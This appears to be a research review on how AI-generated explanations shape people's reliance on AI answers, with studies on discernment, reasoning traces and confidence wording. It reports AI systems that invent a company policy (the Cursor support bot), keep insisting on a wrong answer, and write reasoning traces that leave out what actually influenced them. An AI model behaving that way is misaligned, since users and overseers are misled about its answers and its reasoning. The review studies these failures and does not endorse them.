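# AI-generated explanations and stories that mislead human mental models

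## Explanations, mental models and how misplaced trust is measured

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, programs trained on very large collections of text to write fluently. Chatbots usually justify their answers, and people tend to judge an answer by its justification. This is a problem because a language model can write an equally fluent justification for a wrong answer.

In April 2025, programmers who used Cursor, an AI coding assistant, noticed that switching computers logged them out. One of them wrote to customer support and received a reply, signed "Sam", saying that the logouts were expected under a new login policy. Sam was an AI bot, and *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reported that it had made the policy up. In the wording that eWeek published, the reply called the limit of one device per subscription a "core security feature". This explanation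 was plausible because many software companies restrict logins, usually for security. Some users were already cancelling their subscriptions when one of Cursor's founders apologised on Reddit and wrote that the company was looking into a bug that logged people out.

Anyone who believed the email was left with two false beliefs, one about Cursor's rules and one about who or what had written the email. Psychologists use the term mental model for a person's working picture of how something behaves, which she uses to explain it and predict what it will do next. The email distorted customers' mental models of both Cursor's product and its support desk. Errors about the world and errors about the AI often occur together like this, but one can occur without the other. In September 2026 a video creator known as Husk asked ChatGPT's voice mode how many times the letter e occurs in "seventeen". It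 spelled the word out, counted three, and stuck to that answer through several corrections. It had also indicated that it ran on GPT-6, then OpenAI's new model. According to Landymore (2026), in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted*, an OpenAI employee later explained that the voice mode ran on an older model, which can pass questions to a stronger one but had not done so in this case. Hardly anyone will have left that exchange with a false belief about spelling, but some may well have formed one about what GPT-6 can do.

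People's mental model of an AI shapes how they interpret a bad answer. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) cites work by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro on how users react when ChatGPT returns nonsense. Users with a computer-science background or a lot of practice saw the nonsense as an error and carried on. Novices tended to see it as something the machine had done of its own accord, and found it uncanny.

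### What a chatbot shows beside its answer

An explanation here is text that an AI system gives to support its answer, whether or not the text reflects how the system reached that answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) use much the same definition in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, and one of their test questions illustrates how a bad explanation can mislead. The question was whether all people are born with fingerprints. The wrong answer was yes, and the explanation was that fingerprints form between the 10th and 16th weeks of gestation, under genetic and environmental influences, so that even identical twins have different prints. A reader could check each of those details and find little to object to, but they do not settle the question, because a rare genetic disorder, adermatoglyphia, leaves some people with smooth fingertips from birth.

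Users see explanations in several forms. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) print one calculus problem with the different texts a user might see next to the answer. The problem asks for the integral of x² cos x / (1 + eˣ) from −π/2 to π/2, and the model DeepSeek R1 correctly chose π²/4 − 2 from four options.

R1 writes intermediate text, called the reasoning trace, before it answers. Here the trace runs to several hundred words. It introduces a shortcut for integrals with symmetric limits, expresses doubt about whether the shortcut always holds, derives it again from scratch, integrates by parts, compares the result with the options and ends with remarks about the required answer format. The researchers had another model, GPT-4o-mini, summarize the trace in under 250 words. The summary keeps the shortcut, the integration and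 the result but omits the doubts and repetitions. A post hoc explanation, by contrast, is text that a model writes after the answer is fixed, in order to justify it. In this study, a third model, DeepSeek V3, received the problem and R1's answer and was told to explain why the answer was correct, even when it was wrong.

Most people who use commercial chatbots don't see raw traces. Palod and colleagues say that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show summaries instead. A user who reads such a summary as a record of how the model reached its answer assumes both that the summary matches the trace and that the trace matches the computation that produced the answer.

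Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reports what actually produced the answer, and plausible if it sounds convincing to a reader. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) argues for keeping the two properties separate. Its example is a system in which an extra component, trained on written explanations, produces a text to accompany the model's decision. This training makes the text resemble a good explanation but doesn't tie it to the decision. V3's account of the integral has the same problem, because V3 had no access to the computation inside R1. The mathematics is correct, so a reader who follows it learns something true about the integral. But if she takes it for R1's own method, she also forms a belief about R1 for which she has no evidence.

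Researchers can easily measure whether an explanation is plausible by asking readers. Faithfulness is much harder to measure because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. Researchers rely on proxies instead, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that conclusions from these proxies can vary across tasks and models. Still, researchers have found enough evidence of unfaithful explanations to take the problem seriously. For example, Matton (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, found explanations of medical answers that misstated which evidence had influenced the answers. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) criticizes most evaluations of models' explanations of themselves for looking only at plausibility.

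### Trust, reliance and discernment

Whether explanations do harm depends on what people do with the AI's answers, so it helps to distinguish trust from reliance. Trust is an attitude, while reliance is the act of following the AI's answer, which an observer can record. Either can be high while the other is low. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that a person may have little trust in a system and still have to rely on it, while another may trust a system highly just because it tends to agree with her.

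Overreliance means following the AI's answer when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. In a small preliminary study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people worked through 48 tasks with ChatGPT. Its first answer was right in 34 tasks and wrong in 13, and it gave none in the remaining task. The participants ended up agreeing with 33 of the 34 right answers and 9 of the 13 wrong ones, so there was one case of underreliance and nine of overreliance.

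Some researchers define overreliance more strictly. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), it occurs only when a person starts with the right answer, sees wrong advice and switches. Suppose someone already believed, wrongly, that everybody has fingerprints, and accepted the chatbot's answer that they do. She overrelied on the broad definition but not on the strict one, since her answer would have been the same without the chatbot. The strict definition isolates what the AI changed, but it requires people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed worked this way. Outside the laboratory, people often consult a chatbot because they have no answer yet, and then only the broad definition applies.

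Researchers can't detect either failure from the total number of answers a person accepts. They need to measure discernment, which is how much more often a person accepts right answers than wrong ones. Someone who accepts 90% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones has a discernment of 50 percentage points. Someone who accepts everything or nothing has a discernment of zero.

### One hundred answers

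In an invented example, an AI system answers 100 questions and gets 50 right. Without explanations, a person accepts 30 of the right answers and 25 of the wrong ones. With explanations, she accepts 38 of the right answers and 33 of the wrong ones. The number of answers she accepts rises from 55 to 71, but her correct judgments (right answers accepted plus wrong answers rejected) stay at 55. They total 30 + 25 without explanations and 38 + 17 with them. The explanations made her accept more answers but did not make her better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

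Now suppose 80 of the 100 answers are right and the person behaves as before. Without explanations, she accepts 60% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. With explanations, she accepts 76% and 66%. Explanations now raise her accuracy from 58% to about 68%, so a researcher who ran this version of the study could truthfully report that explanations help people make better decisions. But her discernment is still 10 points with or without them. If only 20 answers were right, the same behaviour would make explanations look harmful.

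| Right answers out of 100 | Explanations | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Acceptance | Accuracy | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | without | 30 (60%) | 25 (50%) | 55% | 55% | 10 points |
| 50 | with | 38 (76%) | 33 (66%) | 71% | 55% | 10 points |
| 80 | without | 48 (60%) | 10 (50%) | 58% | 58% | 10 points |
| 80 | with | 60.8 (76%) | 13.2 (66%) | 74% | 67.6% | 10 points |
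| 20 | without | 12 (60%) | 40 (50%) | 52% | 52% | 10 points |
| 20 | with | 15.2 (76%) | 52.8 (66%) | 68% | 42.4% | 10 points |

The general rule is short. Write p for the share of AI answers that are right, a for the rate at which the person accepts right answers and b for the rate at which she accepts wrong ones. Then

accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b), and discernment = a − b.

If explanations raise a and b by the same amount d, discernment does not change, but accuracy changes by d × (2p − 1). Accuracy stays the same when half the answers are right, rises when more than half are, and falls when fewer than half are. With d at 16 points, accuracy changes by 0, +9.6 and −9.6 points, as in the table.

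The gain in the 80-answer case is real. The person makes more correct judgments because a mostly reliable system deserves more acceptance than she was giving it. But a plain notice about the system's track record could have achieved the same gain, and she would have scored 80 by accepting every answer unread. She also accepts 3.2 more wrong answers along with 12.8 more right ones, so the trade is good only if accepting a wrong answer does less than four times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That is fine for a pub quiz but may well not be for a drug dose, and an accuracy figure will not show the difference because it weighs both errors equally.

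The result of a study on explanations therefore depends partly on how often its AI was right, a rate the researchers usually choose. Palod and colleagues gave each participant eight problems, four with right answers and four with wrong ones, because with a nearly perfect AI, people who trust everything are right most of the time and every kind of explanation seems to perform well. Kim and colleagues also fixed the rate at 50% in their main experiment and did not tell participants. This design is useful for detecting poor discernment, since accuracy in a balanced set changes only when discernment does. But it is a poor guide to how much damage explanations do in ordinary use, where a chatbot may be right much more often. Even in the small preliminary study, the first answer was right about 70% of the time. People's acceptance rates, which stay constant in the table, might also change after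 they had used a more reliable system for a while.

The choice of questions also matters. Kim and colleagues wanted questions that people could not answer from memory, so they kept only those that fewer than half of a pilot group answered correctly. Many of these have a tempting wrong answer. When participants saw the AI's answer with no explanation or sources, they agreed with 67.2% of the right answers and 78.2% of the wrong ones, a discernment of minus 11 points. The researchers attribute this to their choice of questions.

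A study needs to report acceptance of right answers and acceptance of wrong answers as separate figures. Readers can then calculate discernment, and also accuracy for whatever share of right answers they think realistic, if the acceptance rates stay the same. Overall accuracy alone is not enough for this, nor is overall agreement with the AI alone. Studies differ in what they report. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments, all with some objective measure of appropriate reliance, of which 16 reported accuracy, 13 overreliance and 8 underreliance. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes a line of work that tests only whether a person and AI together do better than the person alone, without measuring over- or underreliance.

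Even separate acceptance figures measure only people's final decisions. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that such outcomes can't be used to distinguish people who relied on the AI after some thought from people who complied blindly. They planted plausible errors in a chatbot's replies and logged the clicks, scrolling and pasting of 77 participants. Some of the heavy overreliers hesitated and asked a follow-up question but still adopted the error.

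Ratings of trust are even weaker evidence. The person in the invented example does not know how many of the 100 answers are right. If explanations make her trust the system more, her rating could rise by the same amount in all three versions, even though her accuracy stays the same in one, improves in another and drops in the third. Ratings of explanations have a similar weakness. In the main experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants rated from 1 to 7 how well each response justified its answer. When responses had no clickable sources, adding an explanation raised the average rating from 2.58 to 5.52 for right answers and from 2.81 to 5.51 for wrong ones.

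## How explanations change which AI answers people accept

By 2020, researchers had published several experiments in which people made better decisions when an AI system explained its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, reviewed eight such results and found that in every case the AI alone would have done better than the person and the AI together. In one experiment, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time unaided and 74.6% of the time with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. When the AI is that much more accurate, people do better by agreeing with it more often, even if they get no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, as in the 80-answer case in the previous section.

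Bansal and colleagues therefore used AI systems about as accurate as the participants. They recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks: classifying beer reviews as positive or negative, classifying book reviews the same way, and answering logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for US law schools. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. After screening, about 100 people remained in each condition. Some saw the AI's answer with a confidence score, and others also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation was a set of highlighted words or phrases. For the LSAT, it was an argument of one or two sentences, which a researcher adapted from a preparation book because no automated method could produce a reasonable one. The book justified only the correct options, so the researchers made up matching arguments for the wrong ones.

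Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over the confidence score on any of the tasks. With beer reviews, people were right 89% of the time with the score alone and 88% when highlights explaining the AI's answer were added. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right but less accurate when it was wrong, so overall accuracy changed little. Kim and colleagues later found that explanations from language models also increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. On book reviews, however, people who saw highlights were more accurate when the AI was wrong. The researchers suspect that most people could see those errors and learned from the feedback to trust the AI less.

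### Plain and persuasive narratives

A language model can now write the arguments that Bansal and colleagues had to write by hand, and it can do so in any style. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested whether the style matters. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o short records about individual people and asked it to predict, in one task, whether a secondary-school student would pass a course and, in the other, whether an American adult earned more than $108,000 a year. It was right about 68% of the time on students and 72% to 76% of the time on incomes.

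The 320 participants formed eight groups of 40, one for each combination of task and condition. In the first condition, people saw the record and GPT-4o's prediction. In the other three, they also read a narrative, which appeared word by word as in a chatbot. The plain narrative came from a prompt for just an explanation, the second from a prompt for "a persuasive style", and the third from a prompt for "a propaganda and logical fallacies style". Each person judged 20 cases and learned after each one whether they had been right.

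One income record described a married 28-year-old manager who had a degree and substantial capital gains but worked only 28 hours a week. GPT-4o predicted that she earned more than $108,000, though the short week might seem to count against this. In the plain narrative, GPT-4o wrote that executives often receive bonuses and stock options. In the persuasive one, it suggested that short hours could indicate high hourly pay. In the extreme one, it praised her for wielding her degree "like a sword of triumph" and called the short week a strategic choice.

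People followed the prediction more often with a plain narrative than with no narrative (p = 0.03). The persuasive narrative had a weaker effect that fell short of significance, and the extreme one did not significantly raise reliance either. The differences were small, with the four conditions accounting for about 3% of the variation in reliance. Before the experiment, Marusich and colleagues had predicted that more persuasive wording would raise reliance step by step and lower accuracy, but reliance did not follow that pattern and accuracy did not change detectably (p = 0.44). The extreme wording did slow people down, perhaps because they had to work out how to interpret it.

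Reliance rose but accuracy did not, which is a little odd because GPT-4o was right about 70% of the time. But by the formula in the previous section, a 5-point rise in acceptance of both right and wrong answers would have raised accuracy by only 2 points, which a study with groups of this size could easily miss. For accuracy to stay exactly the same, acceptance of wrong answers would have to rise 2.3 times as much as acceptance of right ones. Marusich and colleagues examined the two separately and found that acceptance of wrong answers rose as much as acceptance of right ones, and in some cases more. This suggests that discernment fell, but they had not planned the comparison and report no significance test for it.

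The result is good evidence that a fluent narrative can raise agreement without rhetoric. It is weaker evidence that rhetoric never works, because a style full of propaganda and fallacies is easy to recognise, and a skilled persuader would avoid it. The researchers also had the newer GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 write narratives from the same prompts. The three styles differed in tone in similar ways to the original narratives, but no participants read the new versions.

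### Traces, summaries and two-sided explanations

Palod and colleagues varied the kind of text rather than its style. They wanted participants who could follow an explanation but usually could not solve the problem, so they recruited high-school graduates and used problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. Each participant saw eight answers from DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

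The study had five groups of 25 people. The first saw only R1's answer. The second saw the answer with R1's reasoning trace, the third with a summary of the trace, and the fourth with a one-sided post hoc explanation that argued for the answer. The fifth saw a two-sided explanation, in which another model gave reasons the answer might be right and reasons it might be wrong.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discernment |
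|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

The table shows the acceptance rates that Palod and colleagues report directly. They also report each group's accuracy and its recall, the share of right answers that people accepted. Because half the answers were wrong, acceptance of wrong answers should equal 100 − 2 × accuracy + recall. In the order of the table, this gives 53%, 58%, 55%, 52% and 47% for wrong answers, compared with 61%, 75%, 76%, 65% and 68% for right ones. These figures all differ from the table's by less than two points. In the table, people accepted wrong answers as often with a trace as with the answer alone, but in the calculated figures they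 accepted them two points more often with a trace.

In Palod and colleagues' study, acceptance of right answers rose by about 15 points with traces, while acceptance of wrong ones rose by 0 to 2. With one-sided explanations, the rises were about 14 points and 4 or 5 points. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", meaning that they raise acceptance whether or not the answer is right. If that were true, acceptance of right and wrong answers should have risen by similar amounts. People also told right answers from wrong ones better with each of the four kinds of text than with the answer alone.

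The paper's main measure, false trust, is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. Palod and colleagues write that traces and post hoc explanations significantly increased it over the baseline, but in their figures it fell from 47.3% for the answer alone to 43.9% with one-sided explanations and 41.9% with traces. They attribute the high baseline to participants' limited knowledge of the subjects, which left them unable to judge a bare answer. That may well be right, but it would mean that the traces and explanations helped.

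The sample is too small to settle the question. Each acceptance rate in the table rests on about 100 judgments. If the judgments were independent, the 95% interval for the effect of traces on acceptance of wrong answers would run from about −14 to +14 points, so the study could easily have missed a harmful effect of 10 points. For right answers, the interval would run from about 2 to 28 points. The true intervals are probably wider because each person made several judgments. To reliably detect a 5-point change in acceptance of wrong answers, a study would need roughly 1,600 judgments of wrong answers per condition, or 400 people judging four wrong answers each.

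The evidence for the two-sided explanation is slightly better. In a statistical model that allowed for differences between people and between problems, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.73 times as high with a one-sided explanation as with a two-sided one (p = 0.017). Accuracy was also higher with the two-sided explanation than with the answer alone (p = 0.032). But these are two of 15 comparisons, and comparing the same accuracy rates more simply gives a gain of 7.3 points, with an interval from −2.6 to +17.0. Palod and colleagues call the two-sided explanation the only condition that genuinely improved discernment, although people did equally well with traces.

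Bansal and colleagues had tried something similar on a larger sample. They highlighted the words in a review that supported the AI's verdict and those that supported the opposite verdict. In a pilot study this reduced the tendency to accept wrong answers, but in the main study it did not raise overall accuracy. Perhaps readers need a full argument against the answer, not just highlighted words. Still, the "might be wrong" half of a two-sided explanation can have little substance. In the calculus problem from the previous section, where R1's answer was correct, it consisted mostly of mistakes somebody could make, such as mishandling the substitution or forgetting a factor of one half. Text like this may make readers more careful without showing them which steps to check.

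After judging each answer, participants said whether the text had helped them understand how the AI reached it. Their responses provide the best support for the idea that traces persuade indiscriminately. Participants said yes for 83.0% of one-sided explanations, which a different model had written afterwards, but only 56.5% of traces. Counts calculated from the published percentages show that when participants found the trace helpful, they accepted 55 of 62 right answers (89%) and 43 of 51 wrong ones (84%). When they did not, they accepted 20 of 38 right answers (53%) and 11 of 49 wrong ones (22%). Discernment was therefore about 4 points with helpful traces and 30 points with unhelpful ones.

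One reading is that people believe an answer when its trace makes sense to them, whether or not the answer is right, and grow suspicious when the trace is confusing. Suspicion helped here because confusing traces came with wrong answers slightly more often than with right ones. However, participants rated the trace after judging the answer, so some may have called it helpful because they had already accepted the answer. The experiment can't distinguish between these two explanations.

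### The cost of checking

The results so far might suggest that people simply defer to anything that looks like a reason. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, disagree. In their view people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they stand to gain, and most experiments have used explanations that take about as much effort to check as the task takes to do. A simplified version of the account fits in one line. A person checks an answer when

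q × s × v > c,

where q is how likely she thinks the AI is to be wrong, s is the chance that checking would expose the error, v is what avoiding the error is worth to her, and c is the effort that checking takes.

To test the account, the researchers asked people which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some conditions it also highlighted a path to that exit, which went through a wall whenever the answer was wrong. The highlighted path reduced overreliance on large mazes, which are hard to solve unaided, but had no detectable effect on small and medium ones.

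The most instructive comparison kept the content of the explanation the same and changed only the effort needed to use it. Some participants saw the path highlighted on the maze, while others read it in words ("left, up, right, up") and had to trace it themselves. Those who read it in words overrelied on the AI more than those who saw the highlighted path, and about as much as people who saw no explanation. In another condition, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and participants accepted none of the wrong answers, although only 15 people took part.

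People also followed fewer of the AI's wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the mazes in this experiment, so checking its answers perfectly would have earned people, on average, at most 12.5 cents more per maze at the higher rate and 0.25 cents more at the lower rate.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues more generally that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. On this view, it hardly matters whether the explanation is faithful. A highlighted path is useful even if the AI found the exit in some other way, while a faithful list of the factors behind a prediction does not establish that the prediction is true. Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier results by whether the explanation allowed verification. In the five cases where it did, the person and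 the AI together outperformed either one alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not. In the last three they did, but people did as well with just the AI's answer and confidence score. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification, and they concede that verifiability is a matter of degree.

The account based on checking effort explains much of the evidence above. Nobody can verify from a short record that a student will pass a course, and GPT-4o's narratives mostly repeated facts already visible in the record, so the account predicts no gain in discernment. Marusich and colleagues found none. Checking an LSAT argument takes about as much thought as answering the question. In Bansal and colleagues' study, only 2% of the people who worked on those questions reported using the explanations to check the AI.

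The exam problems are a harder test, because someone with enough mathematics can check a derivation line by line. Participants said before each answer whether they could solve the problem. Those who thought they might solve it given more time should benefit most, since they could presumably follow the working. Their accuracy was 47.4% with the answer alone and 51.8% with a summary, but 61.0% with a one-sided explanation, 61.7% with a trace and 64.0% with a two-sided explanation. Summaries tend to leave out the working. The summary for the calculus problem replaces the integration by parts with a remark about "performing the necessary calculations", so readers can't check that step.

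But people who said they could not solve the problem improved as well, from 46.7% with the answer alone to 57.0% with a summary and 58.9% with a trace. Probably few of them checked the mathematics, but they may have picked up on cues such as a rambling or hesitant trace. If people do rely on such cues, a developer who replaces messy traces with tidy text will remove them. All these subgroups are small, however, so the differences could also be noise.

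The account has two more serious difficulties. The first is that, as tested in the mazes, it predicts that an explanation too laborious to check will not change overreliance, yet Bansal and colleagues found that explanations could make people accept more wrong answers. The account could be extended by adding that an explanation can also make the AI seem more competent, which lowers q and with it the incentive to check. The maze experiments were unlikely to detect this effect because Vasconcelos and colleagues deliberately removed whatever might affect trust. They called the system only "the AI", presented its answers as suggestions that people could reject, and said nothing about its accuracy.

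The second difficulty concerns s, the chance that a check exposes the error. In the mazes, every wrong answer came with a visible flaw, but a language model's wrong answers may not. In the fingerprint example from the previous section, each detail of the explanation was true and the answer was still wrong, so a reader who checked every detail would have found no flaw and might have become more confident. Easier checking reduces overreliance only if errors leave signs that the reader can find, and a text written to deceive would hide those signs.

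### Trials with clinicians

A trial in US hospitals shows that even a visible mark may not be enough. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 states to diagnose patients from written case descriptions. According to MDedge, a medical news site, 226 clinicians saw the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without. Physician's Weekly (2023) reports that all the patients had acute respiratory failure and that the clinicians had to decide whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The clinicians diagnosed two of the nine cases without any AI advice, to measure their unaided accuracy.

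Some of the predictions came from a standard model and others from models the researchers had deliberately biased. The standard model and its explanations raised clinicians' accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over their baseline. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points. Jabbour and colleagues found that explanations did not mitigate the harm, even though, as the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes, they showed that a biased model was using irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

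Under the simplest version of the checking-cost account, this should not have happened, because these were trained professionals and glancing at the highlighted area takes little effort. The account probably needs to add that a clinician has to know what a highlight means before it can warn her. Anyone can see that a path through a wall is illegal, but concluding from a highlighted bone that the diagnosis is unreliable takes some understanding of how these models work. A clinician without that understanding may assume that the AI has noticed something she missed. Jabbour draws a similar lesson, that clinicians need explanations they can understand.

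Newer clinical studies have mostly not tested this question as directly. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first unaided, then with an AI's prediction, and finally with an added map of the image regions behind the prediction. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with the prediction and 88.5% with the map. The last increase was not statistically significant, so nearly all of the gain came from the prediction itself. However, these overall accuracy rates could hide a rise in the acceptance of wrong predictions, as Bansal's 89% and 88% did.

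In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, clinicians did better when the AI's advice came with an explanation, but the study included only cases in which the advice was correct, so every increase in agreement with the AI counted as an increase in accuracy. The researchers acknowledge this and recommend that future studies include AI errors.

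## What people come to believe about the AI and about their own knowledge

An AI's explanations leave people with an impression of the AI that they carry into later questions. Acceptance rates don't measure this impression, only what people did with each answer. People may overestimate the AI's confidence in its answers, or assume it reached them the way it describes. If they rely on the AI often, they may also lose track of what they know themselves.

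### How sure the model is and how sure it sounds

A language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text. When it answers a multiple-choice question, a researcher with access to those probabilities can see how it divided them among A, B, C and D. If it gave C 0.46 and every other option less, it answers C, and researchers call the 0.46 its confidence. Answers with higher confidence tend to be right more often. Chatbot users normally see only the answer and a supporting explanation, which can sound the same whether the model's confidence was 0.46 or 0.95.

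*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) measured the gap between models' confidence in their answers and people's confidence in those answers. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers recorded each model's confidence and prompted it to explain its answers. In the first experiment, 122 people each read 40 of these explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was right.

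The researchers scored the estimates by pairing right answers with wrong ones and counting how often the right answer had the higher figure. Guessing would give 50%. The models' own confidence ranked the right answer higher in 75% to 78% of pairs, but participants' estimates did so in only 59% or 60%. Most of the models' information about which answers to doubt did not reach participants through the explanations.

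People also overestimated how likely the exam answers were to be right. The choice of questions may partly explain this, because GPT-3.5 got only 55% of them right and PaLM2 50%, which is probably less than people expect of a chatbot. The paired comparison is more robust, since it depends only on whether people gave right answers higher estimates than wrong ones.

A second experiment varied the length of the explanation. For GPT-3.5, the long version had a median of 115 words and the short one 34. A third version, of about nine words, gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure". People were more confident in an answer with a short explanation than with none, and more confident still with a long one. But they ranked right answers above wrong ones in 54% of pairs with long explanations and 57% with no explanation, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

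Wording also had a strong effect. People gave lower estimates when the text began "I am not sure" than when it began "I am sure", which would be reasonable if the phrases reflected the model's confidence. But the researchers had told the model which phrase to use, and it filled in reasons to match. One question was about what two carts have in common just after they collide and stick together. The answer, velocity, was correct, but GPT-3.5, told to sound unsure, wrote that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together. A reader would have taken this for real doubt about the physics.

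Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence, by keeping only the ratings where it already did. In this subset, people's estimates tracked accuracy much better. The result is promising, but it comes from sorting existing data, and nobody used such a system. People's own answers to the exam questions did not improve. They mostly lacked the knowledge to do anything except agree with the AI, and chose its answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of those questions.

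All three models are old, and current ones would get many more of these questions right. High estimates might therefore be about right on average today. Users would still have to find the few wrong answers, and a longer or smoother explanation doesn't obviously help them do that. A conversational style may make it harder. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a study by Liao and Sundar in which people's trust in a chatbot rose with how conversational it was, even when it gave them wrong information.

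### Testing stated reasons with planted hints

Even if a model's tone matched its confidence, the reasons it gives might not be the real ones. Readers are poor at telling whether they are. In the study by Palod and colleagues, readers usually thought that another model's post hoc explanations had helped them understand how R1 reached its answer.

Researchers can catch some false explanations by planting a hint. They ask a model a question, then ask it again with an added remark that shouldn't affect the answer, such as "I suspect the answer is B." If the answer changes from D to B, the remark probably caused the change, although a careful study has to allow for answers that change by chance. An explanation that argues for B on its merits and leaves out the remark is unfaithful.

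Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) ran early tests of whether models' explanations reveal what influenced their answers in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude 1.0 prompts that either suggested a wrong answer or included worked examples whose options were reordered so that the correct one was always A. These changes lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points on a set of 13 reasoning tasks, and the models' step-by-step explanations almost never mentioned them.

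The long traces of reasoning models can also mislead readers about what influenced an answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested whether models disclosed their use of six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the trace from Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and the trace from DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Traces that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so readers would be wrong to take length as a sign of openness here.

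These percentages do not measure how often ordinary explanations mislead, because ordinary questions seldom contain a planted hint. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) tested models without hints. They asked whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. Sometimes a model answered yes to both and gave a coherent argument each time, which suggests that it had leaned towards yes and found the reasons afterwards. By their measure, this happened with 13% of question pairs for GPT-4o-mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it wrote a reasoning trace first. Part of the large gap between 0.04% and the same model's hint results must come from the tests themselves, since each can detect only one kind of influence.

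If an explanation doesn't mention a user's hint, that is good evidence that it left out a cause. Mentioning the hint is weaker evidence that the explanation is honest, because the rest of it may still be wrong about what mattered. Misleading explanations make it harder for users to predict what the AI will do. Someone who reads an argument for B on its merits will expect the AI to answer B to anyone who asks. But if the AI chose B because she hinted at it, her colleague may get D, with an equally good argument.

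### Giving up "I don't know"

A person who consults an AI also has to judge whether she knows enough to answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments, with 3,132 participants, on how AI advice affects that judgment. Participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They could always decline to answer, and some could also get an answer from an AI.

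The researchers deliberately made the advice wrong by picking details that online text rarely mentions, so that their model, Step 3.5 Flash, would make up answers. In the first experiment, where people queried the model live, they declined to answer 36% of questions without AI and 6% with it. About one in ten requests to the model failed, so the researchers repeated the experiment with wrong answers it had given earlier. This time, people declined to answer 44% of questions without AI and 3% with it.

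In the other three experiments, half of the participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. In Study 3 the researchers reminded them of this before every question. In Study 4 participants saw the advice without asking for it.

| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
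|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2 | no | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2 | yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3 | no | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3 | yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4 | no | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4 | yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Across the groups with no money at stake, 27.5% of answers were right without AI and 9.2% with it. Only Study 2 asked about confidence, which averaged 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it on a scale from 0 to 100. Constantin (2026), in *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, lists these figures beside the fall from 44% to 3% as though they came from one experiment. In Study 2, people declined to answer far less often to begin with, perhaps because a question about confidence encourages guessing.

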